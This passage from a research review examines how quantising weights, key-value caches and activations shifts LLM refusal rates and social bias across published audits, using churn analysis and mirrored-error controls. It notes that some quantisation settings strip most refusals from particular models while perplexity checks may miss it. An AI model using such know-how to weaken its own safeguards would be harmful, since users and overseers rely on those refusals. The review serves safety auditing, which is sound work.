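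Rounding may not explain all of the AWQ and GPTQ losses. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ, but used only one baseline per model. Many builds were therefore probably compared with an original run in a different program, and programs can differ in how they wrap a prompt in the model's chat format. The BERTScore of both Llama-3.2-1B builds also rose by more than eight points, which rounding error alone is unlikely to cause. Kaya also used two programs, but sent both the same tokens and ran an unquantised baseline in each. Those baselines differed by at most 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

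Kadadekar examined the internals of the AWQ and GPTQ builds to find out why some had lost refusals. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as other neurons. But this ratio was about the same in builds that kept their refusals, so it doesn't explain why the others lost them.

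Prasad and Pal (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, and a panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantisation, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

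Symmetric noise probably doesn't explain that rise. If SmolLM3's margins follow a bell curve, the noise would have to be 2.3 times their spread to double the rate. In the reward models discussed earlier, the noise was at most about a third of the spread. Shifting every margin towards compliance by about half a standard deviation would also double the rate, and seems more plausible.

### A quantised key-value cache

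*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested quantised caches on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving their weights unquantised. Its main measure is the share of original refusals that turn into compliance. For Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache, this share was 15.2% on AdvBench, while perplexity rose by only 3%.

The measure ignores changes in the other direction. The table shows results for six of the models on AdvBench's 520 prompts. The last column can be calculated from the two refusal rates and the number of refusals lost.

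| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusal rate, 4-bit cache | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 465 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% | 26 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 50 | 44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 4 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 98.5% | 0 | 2 |

After quantisation, Mistral-7B stopped refusing 50 prompts and began refusing 44 others, so 18% of its decisions changed but its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points. Symmetric noise about 0.7 times as large as the spread of the margins would change roughly as many decisions and lower the rate by about two points. Mistral's result is therefore mostly churn, and isn't evidence that quantisation biases the model towards compliance. The churn still matters to someone who relies on the model to refuse a particular request.

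Across the eleven models, a 4-bit cache had no consistent effect on the refusal rate. On AdvBench the rate fell in seven models, rose in three and stayed the same in one. On HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests that these models refuse less often, it fell in six and rose in five. The HarmBench rate fell by 44 points in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the changes in the other ten models ranged from −5.0 to +4.4 points.

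Qwen-2.5-7B lost nearly all its refusals, but any ordinary quality check would have revealed the failure. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, and it refused 97% of XSTest's safe prompts. A perplexity check might miss the smaller loss in Yi-1.5-9B with a 3-bit cache. That model's perplexity rose from 5.3 to 6.7, while its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9% to 74.6%.

At 2 bits, all eleven models refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Yi-1.5-9B refused 16.9% of AdvBench prompts and 85.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.0%. Symmetric noise can pull both rates towards 50% but not past it, so it cannot explain why the model refused safe prompts more often than harmful ones. Perplexities at 2 bits ranged from about 100 to 94,000, so many replies were probably close to nonsense, and a judge's labels may mean little for such text. However, human annotators who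 counted garbled replies as refusals confirmed the judge's figure for the 2-bit Gemma-2-9B, which had lost 92% of its refusals.

### Refusals and outlier channels

A 4-bit cache can ruin one model and barely affect another of similar size. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attribute the difference to where a model carries the information that leads to refusal. A few outlier channels (entries of a key or value vector) have a far wider range of values than the rest, and if all channels share one scale, the outliers determine the size of the rounding step.

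Suppose an outlier channel spans 30 units and a channel that matters for refusal spans 1. With 4 bits, the shared step is 30/15 = 2, so every value in the smaller channel may round to the same level. If that channel had its own scale, its step would be 1/15, and its mean squared error would be 900 times smaller. A separate scale would not help the outlier channel, because its range already sets the shared step. How much separate scales help therefore indicates whether the refusal channels are outliers.

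*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured this benefit in each model's most sensitive layer. Giving every channel its own scale prevented all of the refusal loss in Gemma-2-9B, 89% in Mixtral-8x7B and 55% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The channels that carry refusal in Qwen therefore seem to overlap partly with the outliers. Rounding the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of nine models.

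Models also differ in how many layers are sensitive. Quantising only the first layer's cache to 3 bits turned 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals into compliance. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each had this effect on more than 10% of refusals when quantised alone. When many layers are sensitive, damage can build up across them, which may be why finer scales did not help every model. Llama-3.1-8B lost 46% more refusals when groups of 64 channels shared a scale than with a single scale, even though separate scales had prevented 70% of the losses in its most sensitive layer.

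Some of these percentages rest on few prompts. The layer tests used 63, and Gemma's 100% means that separate scales prevented about three lost refusals. The channel account is most convincing as an explanation of the size of the rounding error, which can be predicted from the channels' ranges. Those ranges don't determine whether the error favours refusing or complying.

Refusals depend on the cache's number format as well as its number of bits. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can store the cache in two 8-bit floating-point formats. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the format that has two fraction bits and 7.1% with the format that has three. It lost only 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit grid of evenly spaced values.

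### Quantised activations

None of the tests below counts refusals with only the activations quantised. FP8 and NVFP4 builds often use low precision for both weights and activations, so their results show at most the combined effect of the two.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a developer's own results for one model at three precisions. The 16-bit version refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the FP8 build 89.7% and the NVFP4 build 88.5%. Compliance with harmless requests was 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1%, respectively. The FP8 build also had an FP8 cache, while the NVFP4 build kept its cache at 16 bits. The rates changed only slightly, and in both directions, but the report combines all types of harm into one rate and doesn't count how many individual decisions changed.

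*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested models on the English version of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts. FP8 lowered the share of safe replies from 92.9% to 92.4% in Gemma-7B and from 83.3% to 82.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviations of the measurements, which were between 1.5 and 3.8 points.

The same study shows how a broken build can look safe. SmoothQuant scales down unusually large activations before quantising. The SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B gave no unsafe replies, compared with 6.9% for the original, but it gave no safe replies either, because 99.8% of its output was invalid. An audit that reported only the attack success rate would have rated this build perfectly safe.

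For models with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the available results measure knowledge of safety rather than refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. Plain rounding to nearest lowered three models' scores from between 50% and 69% to about 36% or 37%, but it also made them almost useless at other tasks.

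Four existing methods that transform the weights and activations before rounding did much better. On Llama-3.1-8B they scored between 51.6% and 57.5%, compared with 62.6% for the original. The four methods ranked the same by perplexity as by safety score on this model, although Wee and colleagues argue that perplexity is a poor guide to safety. All the scores fell, but this doesn't show that refusals changed in a consistent direction, because a model can pick the wrong answer about safety and still refuse a harmful request, or pick the right one and comply.

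### Why the audits disagree

Prompts differ in how firmly the original model refuses them. With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B lost 3.7% of its refusals on AdvBench and 13.3% on HarmBench, while Phi-3.5-mini lost 4.8% and 15.8%. The original models refused over 93% of AdvBench prompts, but only 52% and 63% of HarmBench prompts. HarmBench refusals were probably closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, so the same rounding method reversed more of them. An audit that uses only blunt requests will therefore tend to find less damage.

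An audit that uses only harmful prompts can also miss a general change in caution. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose by 3.2 percentage points on AdvBench and 11.3 points on HarmBench, but it also refused 30.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 7.6% before quantisation. Kaya found a similar but narrower change in the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. It refused plain safe requests about as often as the original, but its refusal rate rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

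Judges can agree on the direction of a shift but disagree greatly about its size. When Kaya forced Qwen2.5-3B to open its replies compliantly, the main judge put the 4-bit build's increase in harmful replies at 6.2 points, a second judge put it at 11.0, and the human labels implied 19.4. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rates that the judge and the phrase detector gave for one Mistral-7B build differed by 65 points. No build came off the list of dangerous ones when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced the first judge, so the choice between two strong judges mattered less there than whether a judge or a phrase detector was used.

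Random sampling also adds variation. Chat programs usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), unquantised Llama-3.1-8B flipped its decision on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal found that a higher temperature made decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate changed little. They did not find that quantisation and temperature systematically amplified each other's effects.

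Auditors deal with this randomness in different ways. In the main tests, Kaya took the most likely token at each step and generated one reply per prompt. *Q-resafe* (2025), the longer version of the study by Chen and colleagues, generated 49 replies to each request with different sampling settings. In one of its examples, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe reply into a harmful one. Testing many settings is more likely to reveal such cases than taking a single reply.

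With GPTQ and AWQ, the choice of sample text also matters, because different text leads to different rounding errors even with the same method and number of bits. Chen and colleagues quantised models with several kinds of sample text, including ordinary useful text and directly harmful examples. Kadadekar tested at most one AWQ and one GPTQ build per model, so the audit can't show how much of the loss came from the method and how much from the sample text.

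Builds of the same model can differ even when they were made with the same named method. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 and 20.9 percentage points less often than the baseline, respectively. Kaya made builds of the same model with the AWQ and GPTQ routines in mlx-lm. On jailbreak prompts, the AWQ build complied 1.0 point more often than the original, which could be due to chance, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The two studies used different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the GPTQ build refused less often than the original model in Kadadekar's study and complied less often in Kaya's.

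Kaya's own builds of Llama-3.2-3B gave different results even with the same prompts and judge. The default 4-bit build complied 10.3 points less often than the original, while the Q4_K_M build complied 2.5 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. Random weight errors as large as the real rounding errors also increased refusals in some cases and reduced them in others, so part of the disagreement between audits probably comes from the particular rounding errors in each build.

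Some conversions fail. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted text so badly that Kaya excluded it, and storing some layers at 6 bits did not fix it. The AWQ build of the same model worked normally. If an auditor had counted the failed build's replies without checking its general ability, the result would have looked like evidence about how GPTQ affects safety.

### The sizes of the tested models

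Most audits of quantised weights have used small models. Kaya tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Kadadekar's largest had about 7 billion, and Wee and colleagues included a Llama 2 model with 13 billion. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion or 70 billion parameters, or to the most capable systems, without running the same test on them. Small models may also be unusually fragile. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Park, Kim and Lee, who tested GGUF builds by starting their replies with compliant words and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

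The cache experiments included models with up to 72 billion parameters and suggest that larger models keep more of their refusals at 4 bits. Qwen-2.5-72B refused 99.0% of AdvBench prompts with a 4-bit cache, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 10.0%. Mistral-Small-24B lost none of its refusals, while Mistral-7B lost 50. Size did not help Qwen at 2 bits, where the 72-billion-parameter model refused only 1.5%. The models in each pair also differ in training or internal structure, so size may not be the only cause. All eleven models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the cache experiments did not quantise their weights.

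## Is the direction of the shift set by the model, the bit count or the particular rounding error?

The particular rounding error appears to set the direction, at least in the two small models where Kaya tested this directly. Rounding to 4 bits made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to produce harmful content and Llama-3.2-3B less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts. Reversing the sign of every weight's error reversed both estimated shifts, while random errors of the same size had little effect on average. The bit count can't set the direction, because other 4-bit builds of the same models shifted differently or not at all.

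The result could well have been different. If safety training had left a model near a peak of its refusal margin, almost any disturbance of its weights would make it comply more. All 4-bit builds of that model would shift the same way, and you could predict the rest by testing one. To test this, a researcher has to disturb the weights by as much as rounding does, but in a different pattern, and see whether refusals change the same way.

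Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of quantisation and artificial errors on general ability in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* They added artificial errors as large as those caused by quantising weights and activations to 8 bits, and measured how well the models completed passages of text. In BLOOM models the artificial errors did about as much harm as quantisation, but in LLaMA models they did much more. Whether the errors were normally or uniformly distributed made little difference. Errors concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance, while equally large errors concentrated on large values did the least harm.

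### How Kaya compared each build with its original

Kaya converted Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to 4 bits with the default settings of mlx-lm. One test used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to measure how readily a model continues with harmful content. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

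Both versions of a model answered the same prompts, and only the prompts with different outcomes count towards a shift. When the reply had already begun, 33 requests drew harmful content from the original Qwen2.5-3B alone and 68 from the 4-bit build alone. If there were no real shift, each of those 101 requests would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split this uneven would be rare (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). The shift is (68 − 33) / 562, or 6.2 percentage points, and the churn is 101 / 562, or 18.0%.

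The 8-bit builds show how much churn can occur without a shift. These are the results for replies that had already begun, with shifts measured in points.

| Model | Churn, 8-bit | Shift, 8-bit | Churn, 4-bit | Shift, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

All three 8-bit shifts could be due to chance. Running the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B twice gave identical text, so the program itself added no variation. In the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, 104 labels changed, 52 in each direction. Random sampling changes about as many labels. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of requests, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%.

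Shewale and colleagues also found churn without a shift in the reward models they tested. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Q8_0 builds of two models changed about 1% of decisions, while restarting llama.cpp changed none.

The prompts whose answers are most likely to change can also differ between builds. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) put the same multiple-choice questions to small models with the options in different orders, and recorded how often each question's answer changed. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the original's rates correlated at 0.95 with the 8-bit build's but at only 0.20 with the 4-bit build's. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit correlation was 0.64. A list of fragile prompts compiled on the original is therefore a poor guide to a 4-bit build, especially for the smallest models.

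### Two shifts in opposite directions

Human labels confirm the direction of Qwen2.5-3B's shift but give only a rough idea of its size. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models, without knowing which build had produced which reply. Among the pairs that the judge model had labelled differently, the harmful reply came from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B 34 times and from the original 9 times. The human labels, weighted to represent all 562 requests, give a shift of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

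The interval is this wide because most of the estimate depends on a few pairs. The judge rated both replies harmless for 393 requests, and Kaya labelled a random 25 of these pairs, so each one stands for almost 16 requests, or 2.8 points. The 34 and 9 contribute only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from pairs whose two replies the judge rated the same, and about half a dozen such pairs would be enough to produce them. Kaya was also the only annotator and saw the two replies of each pair side by side. The judge has weaknesses too, since it is a 4-bit model from the same Qwen2.5 family as one of the models under test.

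Qwen2.5-3B's shift seems to occur only with a strongly compliant opening. With the generic opening "Sure, here is", the shift was 4.3 points, not significant after correction. On the jailbreak prompts, where the model began its own reply, compliance fell by 2.3 points, which is within chance.

Llama-3.2-3B shifted in the other direction, with compliance falling by 10.3 points, but only when it began its own reply. Only the original model complied on 54 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, and only the 4-bit build complied on 13. Kaya had first seen a 14.5-point drop on 200 other prompts, then tested for it on these 400. The results for Qwen3-4B show why the second test was necessary. Its compliance rose by 10.0 points on the first set but by only 3.8 on the second, and the second rise was not significant after correction.

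The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B also refused more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B's refusals of these requests fell from 21.0% to 12.4%, and its compliance rose by 3.8 points on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests. Although Kaya reports no significant shift for Qwen3-4B in either main test, these results suggest a small move towards compliance.

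### Imitation rounding errors

Kaya then made 16-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with imitation rounding errors added to their weights. In the mirrored copy, every weight moves as far as under rounding, but in the opposite direction. The shuffled copies rearrange the errors among the weights in each group of 64. The Gaussian copies replace the errors with bell-curve noise of the same overall size in each row of a matrix. Two more copies carry the real error at half and double size.

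The table gives the change in harmful replies for Qwen2.5-3B when the reply had already begun, and the change in compliance with jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.2-3B. The second column shows what happens to a weight of 0.34 that rounds to 0.30.

| Error | 0.34 becomes | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | 0.30 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half size | 0.32 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0.26 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
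| Mirrored | 0.38 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | varies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three copies | varies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random copies | | +0.4 | −1.1 |

As a check, Kaya added the real error at full size to a 16-bit copy of each model. These copies shifted by +4.8 and −10.7 points, close to the shifts in the real builds.

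Both random averages are close enough to zero that the difference could be due to chance. The real builds differ from them by 5.8 and 9.1 points, which is more than chance in the choice of prompts can explain. Neither mirrored copy differs significantly from the original model, but each differs clearly from its real build. Following a decision rule fixed in advance, Kaya therefore attributes both shifts to the specific rounding error and not to a general response of the model.

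But six random copies is a small sample, and Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors. The six shifts for Llama-3.2-3B have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the real build lies only 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so another random error might occasionally produce a shift that large. For Qwen2.5-3B the distance is 2.8 standard deviations. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real build had already shifted, which may make the real error look more unusual than it is. The results are good evidence that the direction depends on which error a build contains, but weaker evidence that rounding errors as a class act differently from random ones.

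*Bits or permutations?* also found that random errors of equal size can have different effects. With noise as strong as 4-bit rounding, the smaller model's accuracy was 38.6% in one draw and 33.4% in another, compared with 35.1% under real rounding. The larger model was much more accurate under rounding (61.8%) than under noise (50.0%). Comparing a rounded model with a single noisy copy could therefore mislead.

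In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points and the Gaussian ones +2.5. Shuffling preserves the sum of the errors in each group, which Gaussian noise changes. If the inputs to a group share a nonzero mean, the shuffled copies would keep part of the mean shift that real rounding causes in the layer's output, and the mirrored copy would reverse that shift. This could explain why shuffling preserved about half of the real shift in points. However, Kaya didn't test the idea, and Qwen2.5-3B's shuffled copies averaged only +0.6.

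### The part that reverses with the error

Comparing an error with its mirror image separates an effect that depends on the error's sign from one that does not:

reversing part = (shift with the error − shift with its mirror) / 2

fixed part = (shift with the error + shift with its mirror) / 2

| Model | Reversing part | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −7.0 | −3.3 |

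For small errors, these parts roughly correspond to the gradient and curvature terms.

The reversing part is larger in both models. Like the gradient term, it depends on which weights were rounded up and which were rounded down, so its direction can vary between builds. Someone who knew all the rounding errors and the model's gradients could in principle estimate it for one build.

A predictable lean would have to come from the fixed part of the shift, which has the same sign whichever way the weights move. Qwen2.5-3B's fixed part is +1.6 points, which is probably within the range expected by chance. Llama-3.2-3B's is −3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −6.6 to 0.0, so up to a third of its shift may be a real lean towards refusing. Even if both figures are real, their signs differ, so the lean would depend on the model and not on quantisation in general. One mirrored pair also measures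 the fixed part for only one pattern of error. The six random copies sample other patterns, and their averages are smaller.

The half-size and double-size copies let Kaya follow the shift along a line from the mirror image of the real rounding error to twice its size. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) had already measured safety along straight lines through the space of possible weights, but those lines followed random directions or connected two models. Along Kaya's line, the shift changes almost in proportion to the error, by +4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B, where one unit is the full rounding error.

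If the fixed part came from curvature, it would quadruple when the error doubled. The double-size copies would then shift by about +15.6 and −27.2 points, whereas the slopes alone would give +9.2 and −14.4. The measured shifts, +10.7 and −17.8, are closer to the slope-only figures. The fixed part therefore either is partly due to chance or levels off as the error grows.

Mirroring the error reverses movement along the refusal direction less neatly than it reverses behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real error at half, full and double size moved the model's state by −0.36, −0.80 and −2.16 units, while the mirrored error moved it by +0.13. The same arithmetic gives a part that reverses with the error's sign, −0.47, and a part that stays the same, −0.34. One Gaussian copy also moved by −0.66 without becoming more harmful. Disturbing this model's weights may tend to lower its position along the refusal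 direction without changing how often it produces harmful content. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real and mirrored errors moved the state by +0.13 and −0.13, consistent with their effects on compliance. But the double-size error moved it by −0.33, towards complying, even though that copy complied least.

### Bits per weight and likelihood

If the size of the rounding error alone determined the shift, builds with fewer bits or a greater loss of general ability would shift more. Kaya estimated that loss from the probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The table shows the result converted to a rise in perplexity. A dash marks a figure that Kaya did not report or that is not comparable.

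| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: perplexity | Qwen2.5-3B: shift | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 0% | +0.7 | 0% | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, 32 weights per scale | 5.0 | +11% | +4.1 | +3% | – |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |
| 4-bit, some layers at 6 bits | 4.8 | +12% | +8.0 | +3% | – |
| 4-bit default | 4.5 | +15% | +6.2 | +4% | −10.3 |
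| AWQ | 4.5 | +8% | +4.8 | +3% | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | failed | – | +4% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | +30% | −0.7 | +7% | −16.0 |

MXFP4 has the fewest bits and raised perplexity most in both models. It produced the largest shift in Llama-3.2-3B's rate of harmful replies but left Qwen2.5-3B's almost unchanged. AWQ, which uses the same file format as the default build, reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M stores as many bits per weight as the build with 32 weights per scale. That build shifted Qwen2.5-3B, whereas Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of the model's labels without a clear net direction.

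Perplexity can be a poor guide to changes in safety behaviour. The half-size copy of Llama-3.2-3B had only 0.5% higher perplexity than the original, a rise that an ordinary check would probably miss, yet its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. AWQ raised the same model's perplexity six times as much without a detectable shift in compliance.

Kaya also measured the cosine similarity between each method's errors and those of the default build, where 0 means the errors are unrelated. In Llama-3.2-3B the similarity was 0.32 for GPTQ and 0.07 for MXFP4. By the slope above, the component shared with the default error would account for about 3 of GPTQ's 5 points but less than 1 of MXFP4's 16. The MXFP4 and default errors therefore moved the model in the same direction despite being nearly unrelated. That could be a coincidence, since there are only two possible directions,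 or the errors could share some feature that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

### Two AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B

Kaya's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B complied about as often as the original (+1.0 point), whereas Kadadekar's refused 22.7 points less often. Kadadekar's build was made using AutoAWQ with 128 weights per scale, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which documents the experiments behind Kadadekar's audit. Kaya used mlx-lm with 64 weights per scale. The two files therefore contain different rounding errors, even though both are called AWQ.

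That difference may not be the whole explanation. According to a judge model, Kadadekar's original refused 100.0% of a mixture of blunt requests and jailbreaks, while the AWQ build refused 77.3%. If the refusal margins follow a bell curve, they must have shifted by well over one standard deviation to produce that drop, at least four times as far as in Kaya's default build. Some of the drop could come from a change of program, since Banterhearts ran the original in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, and the AWQ build in the Transformers library. Running both AWQ files and the original on the same prompts in one program would separate these explanations.

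### Similar controls on a larger model

Kaya tested three small models, so the results don't establish how larger ones respond. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* used similar controls on Qwen2.5-7B, but measured a harmless preference instead of refusals. The researchers trained the model on number sequences generated by a copy that had been instructed to prefer pandas. The trained model then named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

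Two 4-bit methods moved this preference in opposite directions. Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ), which needs no sample text, raised the rate to between 61% and 67%, while NF4 lowered it to between 28% and 30%. Their errors differed in overall size by only about 4%. With HQQ's error in every layer, including the output layer, the preference was 1.33 to 1.40 times as strong as in the original, measured against the neutral models. With the sign of that error reversed, it was 0.90 times as strong. Here too, the larger part of the change (about 0.23) reverses with the error's sign, while the rest (about 0.13) stays the same.

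Gaussian noise lowered the panda rate in all three draws, by between 1 and 22 points, whereas Kaya's six random copies, shuffled and Gaussian together, moved each model in both directions. A preference learned from number sequences may be unusually fragile. Under the same quantisers, models trained openly on text about liking pandas ended up with 0.98 to 1.19 times their original preference, compared with 0.27 to 1.40 times for models trained on numbers. Developers train refusals openly, so refusals might be similarly stable. But the researchers stopped the open training after 9 steps to match the strength of the preference from the number training, which ran for 342 steps. The stability could therefore come from smaller changes to the weights rather than from the open training itself.

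## Do other safety-relevant behaviours shift in a steadier direction?

Two other behaviours shift in a more consistent direction than refusals do. 4-bit rounding usually brings back much of the knowledge that developers trained a model to forget, and coarse quantisation usually makes reasoning models write more before they answer. Almost any disturbance of the weights probably pushes each behaviour in the same direction. Social bias and the errors of AI agents are less consistent, increasing clearly in some models and barely changing in others.

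### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara's *QuantiBias* tests builds of Qwen3.6-27B that range from 16 down to 1.13 bits per weight. Every build refused about 98% of direct harmful requests. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, every build chose the neutral answer for about 97% of the questions that gave too little information to single anyone out.

Ferrara then gave the model 320 open-ended requests in eight languages. Each request left room for the model to introduce a stereotype on its own. Here the result depends on the judge. The table shows the share of answers that endorsed a stereotype.

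| Judge | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the tested model, labelled more stereotypes at 1.13 bits than at 5.24 in all eight languages. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled far more stereotypes than Qwen3-8B in every build, but the rate it measured changed little between builds. That rate rose in Russian, Japanese and Chinese and stayed flat in English and German. Ferrara gives no rate for the unquantised model, so these figures can't show how much social bias quantisation added.

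A second test, in which the model continues a given text, gives better evidence that social bias increases. Both judges found more socially biased continuations at 2.79 bits than at 5.24, and by Claude Sonnet 5's labels the rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0%. But when Ferrara screened smaller models from five families, the stereotype rate rose in three and fell in two between the 8-bit and 2-bit builds. Each of these changes could be due to chance.

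Ferrara argues that decisions not to volunteer a stereotype have narrower margins than refusals, because developers don't train them directly. But any rise from symmetric noise would be hard to detect. Noise a third as large as the spread of the margins would raise a rate of 23.8% by only 1.2 points, too little to show up reliably in 320 answers.

### Changes for particular groups

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It compared ten chat models with 50 quantised builds of them, at 4 and 8 bits, on 13 tests of social bias. After correction for multiple testing, 11.4% of the overall scores had changed significantly, and these changes were as likely to be improvements as declines.

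Individual answers changed much more often than the overall scores. In one conversational test, 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. On most of the multiple-choice tests, answers that the original model was very uncertain about changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2% of the time. Other studies also found that changes in refusals and reward models were concentrated among borderline cases.

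An average can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Hua and colleagues report that social bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. The 18.6% figure is for men in a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the 14.1% figure is for short people in a different model, a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B.

| Builds included | Men | Short people |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | +1.6% | −1.1% |
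| Qwen2.5-14B only | +7% | −10.3% |

Qwen2.5-14B's treatment of the two groups shifted in opposite directions, so a single score would have understated the change. Across all the models, the average change for each group was close to zero. Testers therefore can't assume that a shift in how one model treats a group will also appear in another model.

### Does quantisation undo safety training?

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, argue that coarse rounding returns a model to stereotypes it absorbed before its safety training. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Each version answered 12,148 BBQ questions five times, with some randomness in token choice. No question included enough information to answer it, so the right choice was always "unknown".

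The table shows the average shares of the three possible answers. Rath and Maliakkal report the figures in the first two rows, and the third row is the remainder.

| Answer | 16 bits | 3 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 |
| Stereotype | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 |
| Other group | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 |

All three models chose "unknown" less often as the number of bits fell, and the lost answers went almost equally to the stereotype and to the other group. This looks more like the models failing to detect the missing information and picking one of the groups more or less at random than like a return to old stereotypes, which should have sent most of the lost answers to the stereotype. Mistral-7B fits this explanation less well, because at 3 bits it chose the stereotype more often than the one time in three expected from random choice among three answers.

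Rath and Maliakkal's main evidence is the share of questions on which a quantised build chose the stereotype at least once, among those where the original model never chose it in five attempts. That share was 2.2% to 5.6% at 4 bits, and at 3 bits it was 6.0% for Qwen, 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Phi. This measure starts at zero by definition and can only rise, so it would increase even if as many answers moved away from the stereotype as towards it. A second run of the original model would also increase it. On questions where the original nearly always chose the stereotype, the stereotype's share of answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits.

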